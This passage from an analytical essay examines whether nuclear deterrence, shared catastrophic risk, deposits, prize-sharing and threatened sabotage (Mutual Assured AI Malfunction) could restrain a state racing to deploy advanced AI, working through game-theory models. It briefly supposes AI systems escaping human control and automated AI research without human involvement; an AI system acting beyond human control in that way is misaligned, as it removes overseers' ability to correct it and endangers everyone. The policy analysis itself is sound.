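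Winter-Levy is least certain about cyberattacks on command systems. AI might find weaknesses that no human has noticed, and even a short delay in the launch order would give the attacker more time to hunt for submarines. But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, the networks are redundant, and an attacker cannot test its software on the real target without seeming to start a war. Even a completely successful attack would leave in place Britain's letters of last resort to its submarine commanders and Russia's automatic launch system.

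An attacker would have to get nearly all of this right at once, without a rehearsal, and a president would have to risk the country's survival on a machine's assessment that it had missed nothing. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, whose models of crisis bargaining appeared in the last section, also expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, even suggests that AI may help the hider more than the seeker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI could serve as a "fog of war machine", making deception more effective and so preserving deterrence.

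Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the opposing case on the basis of cost. He argues that disarming strikes have always been physically possible but far too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military equipment tenfold for the leading country. That country could then afford radar satellites to spot submarine wakes, orbital lasers to detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate warheads could also be much smaller, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

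Pimpale's figures do not quite support the conclusion. He illustrates the old balance with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, then supposes that AI reduces the interceptor's cost to $100,000. That is a hundredfold cut, but he predicts a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. A much richer country might still win a contest at equal prices.

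Even a tenfold cut in costs is ambitious on Pimpale's own evidence. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two launch companies he examines. If AI made both free, production costs would still have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale answers that much of the price of components also pays for intellectual labour. This is plausible for specialised instruments that now sell in small numbers, but less so for fuel, metal and the work of the technicians who assemble rockets.

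His argument is stronger on timing. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario, offered as an illustration rather than a forecast, in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the science would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had first deployed. Finding submarines also requires building sensors and putting them in the water, so scientific knowledge alone would not be enough.

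Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could change their conclusion if a lead turned into military advantage faster than the lagging state could adapt. The lagging state would be able to see large numbers of new sensors in the ocean and would have some time to respond. But it might not detect a sudden improvement in how the leader analyses data it already collects, and its forces could be vulnerable for a period without its knowing. That possibility is the most troubling for B, because it would still be relying on a last resort that it no longer had.

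According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars predicted the end of mutual assured destruction as early as 2006 and have since renewed the prediction. On present evidence, the large arsenals of the United States and Russia look likely to survive a gradual AI lead. A smaller arsenal would leave less room for error. Nobody can say much with confidence about a very rapid lead.

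Fear of losing a nuclear deterrent could do harm even if the weapons are safe from attack. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to reliably locate submerged submarines could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. A worried government might disperse its weapons, let junior commanders launch them, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Each measure helps protect the state's ability to retaliate but also makes accidental war more likely.

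### How far the last resort reaches

A surviving nuclear arsenal lets B threaten retaliation if A uses its lead to invade or disarm B. This threat fits the premises of nuclear deterrence much better than a threat to retaliate against AI deployment, which would still not be believable. An invasion is unmistakable, and B would have little left to lose by responding.

B's arsenal could also reduce A's reason to deploy by limiting what A can do with its lead. If deployment brought A 40 instead of 100, the original punishment of 150 would deter A if it saw a 27 per cent chance of retaliation, instead of 67 per cent. B would still have to make that lower chance believable, and its nuclear weapons do not help much with that.

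Nuclear weapons deter less effectively when less is at stake. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, observe that American nuclear weapons did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. They also doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country that lost the AI race could therefore still defend its own territory, but it would lose much of its influence elsewhere.

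Scholars call the underlying problem the stability-instability paradox. When two states are both confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safer using force at lower levels. Goldstein and Salib think a country with a large AI lead might fight proxy wars with impunity and without much raising the risk of all-out nuclear war. Careless AI deployments would be even easier to get away with, because they need not be intended as attacks.

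Even an attack on nuclear forces may fall below the threshold for nuclear retaliation. In June 2025 Ukraine used cheap drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers, although Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* presents the raid as part of a wider failure of nuclear deterrence. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so the raid is a poor guide to what a country at peace would risk.

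The paradox has limits, because a state can make a grave threat useful in a lesser dispute by creating some risk of war instead of threatening certain war (see the last section). Winter-Levy thinks Russia restrains the much richer United States in this way. But this works only when the issue matters enough for the government making the threat to accept the risk itself, and a few days of disruption caused by a foreign AI system would seldom matter that much.

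Protecting an ally by nuclear threat is harder than protecting oneself, because the protector would risk its own cities for someone else's. Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York for Paris, and France built its own arsenal. Most countries that an unsafe AI system might harm have no nuclear weapons. Japan, for example, would have to hope that the United States would threaten China over a deployment that had not hurt Americans, and it would have no protector if the unsafe system were American.

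An AI lead might make the leading state's promises to its allies somewhat more credible. Supporters of damage limitation argue that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so a state able to destroy most of its rival's weapons can make more credible threats to escalate. Critics reply that the remaining weapons would still do unbearable damage. The rival would also see its means of retaliation shrinking, and would have good reason to build more weapons or speed up its own AI programme.

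## Whether the shared danger restrains a racing state

A government that lost control of its own AI system would suffer along with everyone else, so fear of the system might lead it to hold back even if it discounts every foreign threat. Several researchers have modeled this possibility formally and reached conflicting conclusions. In one model, the danger has no effect on the decision to deploy, however great it is. In others, a large enough danger makes it in a government's own interest to hold back. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what each government expects its rival to do.

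### How the danger drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two governments that could each deploy AGI first. Deploying costs I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize worth V, of which the government that came second gets a share S. With probability 1 − π the system causes a catastrophe that costs each government D, whichever of them deployed it. The expected results are:

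- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a government leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. As long as the follower's share, S, is below half, leading is better whenever V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], which does not depend on D.

Suppose deploying costs 1, each government would lose 10 in a catastrophe, the system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, and the follower gets no share of the prize. (These numbers are invented and unrelated to the earlier example of A and B.) The race threshold is then 1/0.6, or 1.67, and it would be the same if each government would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe.

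A government with no rival would deploy only if that was better than doing nothing, which requires V to exceed [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], or 8.33 in the example. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 5, a government that deploys can expect 3 from the prize, less 4 for the catastrophe and 1 for the cost of deploying, for a total of −2. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −4. So it deploys, although both governments would get 0 if neither deployed. A worse catastrophe widens this region because it raises the upper threshold but not the lower one.

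Even the upper threshold is too low for the two governments together, because they would lose a combined 2D in a catastrophe. Deployment benefits them jointly, in expectation, only if V exceeds [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π, which equals 15. With a prize of 10, the government that deploys expects to gain 1 while its rival expects to lose 4. A government can therefore fully account for the danger to itself and still deploy too early.

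Waiting would make deployment safer. In Tan's model, π rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If one year of research brought π to 60 per cent, about 18 more months would bring it to 90 per cent. The joint threshold would then be 3.33, so a prize of 5 would justify deployment. By racing, the two governments accept a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe that an 18-month delay would have cut to 10 per cent.

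The danger can even speed up the race if each government thinks its own engineers are the more careful. Suppose a government puts the chance of safety at 60 per cent if it deploys and 50 per cent if its rival does. Deploying first then appears to reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 1, which exactly covers the cost of deploying. The government would deploy even if the prize were worthless, and a larger D would make it more eager. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of several heads of American AI companies, who have justified racing by citing their rivals' weaker commitment to safety, though they cannot all be the safest.

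The United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of disaster. Tan, who first circulated the model in December 2025, thinks this fits the model, but governments that did not believe the experts would also have sped up. In the model, if leaders thought deployment was 99 per cent likely to be safe, even a government with no rival would deploy for any prize above 1.11.

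### What a government expects of its rival

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one government waits, its rival will deploy instead. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way, so each government should treat the other's acceleration as the default.

But the rival might wait too. Tan's model leaves this out, though it is easy to add. Suppose State A thinks that if it holds back, State B will also hold back with probability q, and that both will then get 0. The follower's share is still zero. By waiting, A now expects to lose (1 − q)(1 − π)D, because the catastrophe can happen only if B deploys. By deploying, A still runs the whole risk, since its own system creates it. The two choices are equally good when

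V = [I + q(1 − π)D]/π.

This brings D back into the calculation, in proportion to A's belief in B's restraint. With I = 1 and π = 0.6, the prize that would tempt A to deploy is:

| A's belief that B will hold back (q) | Catastrophe costs 10 | Catastrophe costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8.33 |
| 1 | 8.33 | 15 |

If A is certain that B will deploy, Tan's threshold applies. If A is certain that B will wait, A decides as if it had no rival. Expecting B to wait also gives A less reason to deploy first for safety's sake. In the example with chances of 60 and 50 per cent, a worse catastrophe makes A more cautious once q is above 20 per cent.

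The larger the prize, the more A must trust B before it will hold back. When a catastrophe costs 10, A will hold back from a prize of 2 if it sees more than a 5 per cent chance that B will do the same. For a prize of 5 the chance must be more than 50 per cent, and for a prize of 8 more than 95 per cent. Above 8.33, A will deploy even if it is certain that B will hold back. Fear of catastrophe therefore restrains A least when A hopes for a decisive advantage.

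These figures may be slightly too pessimistic, because they are based on a payoff of 0 for both governments if they wait. If waiting made the system safer, both could expect a payoff above 0 later, and each would need less trust to hold back now.

B faces the same decision, which depends on what it expects A to do. For any prize between 1.67 and 8.33, it is stable for both governments to wait and also for both to deploy, because each will do whatever it is confident the other will do. So throughout Tan's suicide region, mutual restraint would also be stable if the two governments could come to expect it.

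This also changes the meaning of Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons. Tan argues that in a nuclear standoff, a more destructive war does make a first strike less attractive. The prize needed to justify a strike is [I + (1 − π)D]/π, where π is now the chance of disarming the enemy completely. This is the AI deployment formula with q = 1. Tan gets it by assuming that a state that does not strike will survive, which means its rival won't strike either. Assured retaliation gives nuclear powers a reason to expect this of each other, but two governments racing to deploy AI have no equally good reason to expect restraint.

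Some American officials seem to expect very little restraint from the shared danger. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to President Trump, as saying that China has "already rejected" a slowdown and that the United States could not verify a Chinese promise anyway. Verification is one way to raise q, so Sacks was in effect giving two reasons to think q is low. He may also have been bargaining, since the two countries' presidents were due to meet the following week.

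There is some reason to think q should be higher. According to the same report, American companies are pursuing the most advanced systems, while China concentrates on getting cheaper, open models into wide use. A government with China's priorities might be less tempted to rush out a dangerous frontier system. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the same week that the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI. But a former official's remarks do not commit Beijing to anything, and its priorities could change quickly if a decisive advantage seemed within reach.

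### Models in which restraint can pay

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation, models an earlier moment in the race, before either government has committed itself. Each of two governments chooses a careful "baseline" programme or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. They choose at the same time and agree about the risks and benefits. Exactly one will then build AGI. If both choose the same programme, each is equally likely to build it. If only one accelerates, the careful government builds it with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both bear the same loss from the added danger.

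The outcome depends on whether this shared cost is smaller or larger than

(0.5 − x) × (first mover's payoff − second mover's payoff).

This expression is the expected benefit of accelerating, before counting the danger. If the shared cost is smaller than this benefit, the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both were careful. If the shared cost is larger, they are in a coordination game, where each prefers to be careful if the other is careful and to accelerate if the other accelerates.

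For example, suppose the first mover gets 100, the second mover gets 20, and x is 0.3. The benefit of accelerating is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. A government facing a careful rival expects 60 if it is careful too. If the shared cost is 10, it expects 66 by accelerating, so it accelerates. If the shared cost is 20, it expects only 56 by accelerating, so it stays careful.

If the rival is accelerating, however, the government suffers the shared harm whether or not it accelerates too. The harm therefore cancels out, as it does in Tan's model, and accelerating raises the government's payoff by 16 no matter how large the harm is. The two models give different results because Tan considers only a rival that will deploy, while Abraham and colleagues also consider a careful one.

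Calling the situation a coordination game can make restraint sound easier than it is. With a shared cost of 20, a government should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 80 per cent likely to be careful. With a shared cost of 100, that threshold falls to 16 per cent. Here too, the danger reduces how much trust restraint requires, but some trust is still needed.

Abraham and colleagues extend the model to a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and lesser AI earns money in the meantime. Those earnings can outweigh the danger. In an example with the same shared cost of 20, accelerating against a careful rival earns 1 extra in each round without AGI, and each government must stick to the programme it first chose. Accelerating is then the better choice if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but being careful is better if the chance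 is 50 per cent. A government that thinks AGI is far off may therefore race for ordinary profits, even though it would be more cautious if it thought AGI was close.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a harsher game. The United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons made possible by AGI, repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear only once the model includes risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. The more hopeful models include this shared danger from the start, so Root's pessimism about the one-shot game does not contradict them.

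Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), most of them philosophers, reach a more optimistic result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not yet been peer reviewed. They ask when pausing work on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and that a state that pauses to make its system safe and still wins has no chance of causing one. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

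Let r be the risk from racing, W the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, P the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ the technological uncertainty. If its rival pauses, the state should pause when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−r/σ))(1 − P)/r − 1.

If its rival races, it should pause only when

C ≥ (1 − r)W(e^(r/σ) − 1)(1 − P)/r − 1.

For two equally capable states, these formulas give the following thresholds:

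| Conditions | Cost at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in the same position as in RAND's coordination game, and whether they race depends on trust. Above 8.9 times, fear of catastrophe is enough to make each state pause whatever the other does. Greater uncertainty lowers both thresholds because it makes the advantage from cutting corners less reliable.

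Fear alone could be enough in Roussel and colleagues' model because they assume that a paused state can still win, so the danger does not cancel out against a racing rival as it does in the other models. In the top row of the table, a state that pauses while an equally matched rival races has about an 18 per cent chance of coming first, and its system would then be safe. Pausing therefore cuts the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent. The assumption makes sense if "pausing" means going more slowly and testing thoroughly. If a paused state could never win, it would not pause alone however bad a catastrophe would be, and Tan's conclusion would hold again.

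The shared danger may not restrain unequal states equally. Suppose one state leads by slightly more than its rival could gain by cutting corners, so that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. With C at 3 and the other conditions as in the top row, the leader pauses even if its rival races. But the laggard races, because the leader's pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Subversion". If the United States is ahead, as Trump insists, Beijing's fear of a catastrophe matters more than Washington's.

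In this model, whether the shared danger restrains a state depends on how bad its leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think this belief is growing stronger. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which has more than 30,000 signatures, polls showing public alarm, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. Much of this evidence is several years old, and a government gives up little by signing a declaration. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

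Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But each government can choose only its own restraint. Whether that is rational depends on what it expects the other to do, unless the danger is great enough to justify pausing even if the other keeps racing.

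Restraint may also become harder as the danger grows. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose AI capabilities can exceed a safety threshold that rises at a fixed speed, for example because safety research progresses steadily. When the firms are equally capable, both pause if they are not too far above the threshold, but race if they are further above it. This may be partly because a pause would then have to last much longer before the threshold caught up with their capabilities. Governments differ from profit-seeking firms, but if they behaved similarly, they would have to start holding back before the danger was most obvious.

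### Whether a warning shot would slow the race

Tan argues that a limited AI disaster, comparable to Chernobyl, would not slow the race by itself, although many people expect such a "warning shot" to frighten governments into cooperating. It would raise governments' estimate of D, the harm a catastrophe would do, but D has no effect on the race threshold. If each government thought its own system was safer than the other's, the warning would make both hurry. Tan makes an exception for a disaster bad enough to make governments change the rewards and penalties of the race.

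This argument looks too strong even on Tan's own terms. A disaster would probably also make governments think their systems less likely to be safe. If π fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the race threshold would rise modestly, from 1.67 to 2.5, even with no trust, because an unsafe system is less likely to deliver the prize. For a government that saw an even chance of restraint by its rival, the same fall would raise the threshold from 5 to 10.

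A warning shot could also change q. A rival would have more reason to expect restraint if the country where the accident happened visibly slowed down, and less if that country blamed foreign sabotage or hid what had happened.

The months after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 offer a small and ambiguous test. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that in September Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development to let safety research catch up. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. It is unclear how much the break-in contributed to these calls. The Associated Press reported that Trump nevertheless resisted tighter regulation, saying it could let China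 overtake the United States. His stated objection was about China rather than the size of the danger, as one would expect from a leader with a low q.

### A deposit the deployer would forfeit

If fear of a shared catastrophe is not enough, the rules could add a loss that falls only on whoever deploys. Tan proposes that developers leave a deposit with an independent custodian before deploying and forfeit it if they act unsafely. The custodian must hold the money in advance because the worst kind of catastrophe would leave nobody to collect a fine. This deposit puts at risk the wealth of A, the state that wants to deploy, unlike the deposit in Schelling's method, which made B's threat believable.

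The follower has no deposit to lose, so this loss does not cancel. With no share for the follower, a deposit of size d raises the race threshold to [I + (1 − π)d]/π. A deposit of 2D, or 20 in the example, raises it from 1.67 to 15, the level that serves the two governments' joint interest. The deposit must be twice D to make the deployer count its rival's expected loss as well as its own. Smaller deposits raise the threshold proportionally less, so a deposit of 5 would raise it to 5.

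Tan describes the terms of forfeiture inconsistently. In the text, the developer loses the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the equations, it loses the deposit only if the system fails. The first rule is easier to enforce and needs a smaller deposit, since a certain loss of 8 deters as much as a 40 per cent chance of losing 20. It also gives the developer a clear way to avoid the loss, which is to get the certificate.

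Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe. The scheme is better suited to survivable accidents, where a company might cover much of the harm. Tan also concedes that a developer might choose to lose a large deposit rather than be dominated by its rival.

The more basic problem is that the scheme needs an enforcer and, as with B's deposit, no court has that power over states. If the United States or China agreed to pay, an outside body would have to decide that the country's system was not properly certified, and then keep the money even though that country might by then have the most powerful AI in the world.

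The two rivals could hold each other's deposits instead. B's threat to keep A's money would then be easy to believe, because B would profit from doing so. But B would profit just as much from keeping the money when A had done nothing wrong, so A might never pay in.

Each government could also demand deposits from its own companies, which, unlike states, are subject to courts. A rival state would benefit only if it could see that the government enforced the rule. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, which models restraint between states that cannot directly observe each other's compliance, concludes that a state that cannot see into its own AI industry cannot prove that it is holding back. A government that feared losing the race would also be tempted to waive the deposit for its leading company, the one for which the rule would matter most.

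### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to make coming second less painful. If the winner had to give its rival a share of the gains, a government would have less to fear from waiting. The race threshold reaches the joint optimum when the follower's share is

S = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D].

In the example, the required share is 4/9, or about 44 per cent. It rises as the catastrophe gets worse but never reaches half. At half, no prize would be large enough to start a race, because the follower would get as much as the leader without paying the cost of deploying.

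At a share of 4/9, A also no longer needs to trust B, because it would hold back whatever it expected B to do. With a prize of 5, A would expect −3.33 if it deployed, −2.67 if B deployed instead, and a better result still if neither did. This ranking holds for every prize below 15. In the model, then, a large enough share restrains A when fear of the catastrophe alone would not.

But it does so only if both governments believe the winner will share the prize. Tan suggests a treaty based on the "windfall clause", an existing proposal for spreading the profits of advanced AI. Such a treaty could divide profits and access to new medicines. Military superiority is much harder to divide, and a state with a decisive advantage could refuse to share without fearing the consequences. If A thought that each state, itself included, had only a half chance of keeping its promise, a nominal share of 4/9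 would be worth 2/9 to A, and A would deploy for a prize of 3 or more.

A promise to share the prize would be easier to enforce before any state had won the race. RAND finds that fear of sharing in a catastrophe deters some cheating, but that a state which cheats purely to get ahead will stop only if others can detect it. As AGI begins to look imminent, the threat of later punishment deters less, and only arrangements that tie a state's position after AGI to its earlier conduct may still work. RAND therefore advises governments to develop such arrangements early, while they can still detect and punish violations. Prize-sharing could be one such arrangement if a state that cheated lost its share.

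## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government that does not trust its rival to hold back could try to stop the rival's project. This changes the payoffs from carrying out State B's threat. In the earlier example, B lost 80 when State A deployed, and would lose another 60 by retaliating afterwards, without undoing any of the damage. If B instead wrecks A's project before A can deploy, it still loses 60 but avoids losing the 80.

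Sabotage may fail. If it works with probability s, B gives up 60 to avoid an expected loss of 80s, which is worthwhile only if s is above 75 per cent. But if A's system would give A a decisive advantage and B would lose 1,000, a 6 per cent chance of success is enough. A threat of sabotage could therefore be most believable when a decisive advantage is at stake, which is when B may be unable to punish A afterwards.

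### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) centres on this idea. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI training-data company Scale AI. They argue that a state whose rival is racing towards superintelligence is in danger whether or not the rival keeps control of its system, and so will try to disable the project first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

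The trigger for sabotage is a "destabilizing" AI project, a term the paper does not define precisely. Hendrycks has since given the example of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement, which he calls an "intelligence recursion". This kind of self-improvement might turn a small lead into a huge one. A recursion would happen inside a company or government laboratory, so the trigger does not depend on a public release. The trigger would not cover a poorly tested system whose worst likely effect is a power cut.

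The response is supposed to escalate in steps, from espionage to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough. MIRI notes that the threat shifts from denial to punishment at the last step.

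Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to make the standoff less dangerous. Governments should tell one another which projects they would attack and how far they would go. They should build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and find ways to distinguish a destabilising project from an ordinary consumer service. Later they could add verification, such as checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections.

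Under MAIM, states are also supposed to leave their AI projects open to attack, because a project that nobody can sabotage removes the deterrent. This is harder for a government to accept than the other measures. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, concludes that a supporter of MAIM should not want American companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security also makes it easier to steal a model. One defender of the proposal, in an online discussion, counted theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the leader and the thief. Theft also puts a dangerous system in the hands of another government, which may be no more careful with it.

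### A description or a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM mainly as a description of the current situation. They think states can already watch and cripple one another's large AI projects and have strong reasons to, so the standoff exists whether or not anyone recommends it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which sets out the same proposal, is a little more cautious and predicts that MAIM will become the default as nations recognize the possibility.

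In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper doesn't make clear whether it is predicting sabotage or endorsing it. Delaney concludes in a later review that it does both. The paper forecasts that states will attack threatening projects, and it recommends keeping those projects vulnerable because the alternatives look worse. It also recommends that governments develop the means to attack, though it does not urge anyone to attack now.

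There is little evidence that governments today behave as MAIM describes. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think in these terms. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. MAIM's forecast may still be right, because it concerns what governments would do if superintelligence looked close. Root's model, in which the two countries sabotage each other in a single round, assumes that they already understand the stakes.

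Researchers also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these words better describe a bid for total dominance, and that disabling such a project is self-defence. This reply would be reasonable if both governments agreed that a bid was under way. But a government that thought it was only training a better commercial model would regard the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

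### Whether a rival could see the danger coming

B cannot attack in time unless it knows how far A has got. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to observe, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they are poor measures of progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had needed much less money and infrastructure than its leading American competitors. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

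A state could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might attack because it mistook this for a rush to build superintelligence. Or American intelligence might overlook a new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 in every 100 large AI projects are dangerous, and that a certain warning sign appears in 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Among 100 projects, the sign would appear in 4.5 dangerous ones and 9.5 harmless ones on average. If a government attacked whenever it saw the sign, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

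Even with good intelligence, B might never find the right moment to act. MIRI points out that AI's help to researchers grows smoothly, so A can approach a full recursion by small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. A company does not need to aim at automated research, because training a model to program better will probably make it better at AI research too. The model's abilities can also improve considerably after the main training run, in ways its own developers do not fully foresee, and a foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

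Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line because, in most projections, it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly where that line is, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws likewise rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. Where a line is unclear, governments can clarify it through talks or, if talks fail, through early, limited sabotage.

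They are right that a vague threat can deter. Delaney also gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what such an aircraft must do before NATO shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would. In these cases, however, both sides can see the conduct, whether it is a blackout or an aircraft over the border, so only the response is uncertain. With a recursion, B would also be uncertain about the conduct.

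Months may not be long enough either. Suppose a recursion takes three months to give A a decisive lead, and B needs a month at each step of the ladder to act, see the effect and decide what to do next. If B starts with espionage, it will have time only for covert sabotage and open cyberattacks before A wins. To be sure of stopping A, B would have to skip the early steps, which are meant to keep the crisis under control.

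A threat of sabotage gives A an extra reason to hide its progress, and AI Frontiers expects states to add disinformation to secrecy for this purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore only partly right that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Espionage makes the problem worse, because a spy who can measure A's progress can often steal A's methods too, and A cannot tell which the spy came to do.

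### Whether sabotage would stop a project

The best-known precedents come from nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq never got the reactor working, but researchers do not agree on how long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route but also prompted Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined weapons programme.

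Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. MIRI reports that the worm probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's enrichment programme range from almost nothing to about two years.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which they described in September 2025 as ongoing. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. American military intelligence estimated in a leaked early assessment that the programme had been delayed by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. International inspectors also lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium.

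These cases suggest that sabotage usually only delays a programme, so the attacker may have to strike again. They also show that an attack can make a programme harder to monitor, because the owner hides it or inspectors lose access. This would be a serious problem for MAIM, since further sabotage depends on knowing where the project is.

AI projects may be even harder to stop. MIRI notes that if a training run goes wrong, the developer can return to an earlier saved version, and that many kinds of AI chips are run by different organisations in many places. An attack would probably be noticed and contained before it reached most of the chips. Rehman and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

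In other respects AI projects are more exposed than nuclear ones. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply of advanced chips depends on so few companies that a powerful state could block it for months or years. To protect itself against all this, a company would have to spend time and money that it would rather spend on getting ahead. This reply is convincing for the next few years, although blocking the chip supply would not affect the chips that A already has.

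A short delay may also matter more in AI than it did in Iraq's nuclear programme, where six months made little difference. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote. If so, setting American developers back by six months would have erased the American lead. But B would then be level with A or ahead of it, and A would have the same reason to sabotage B.

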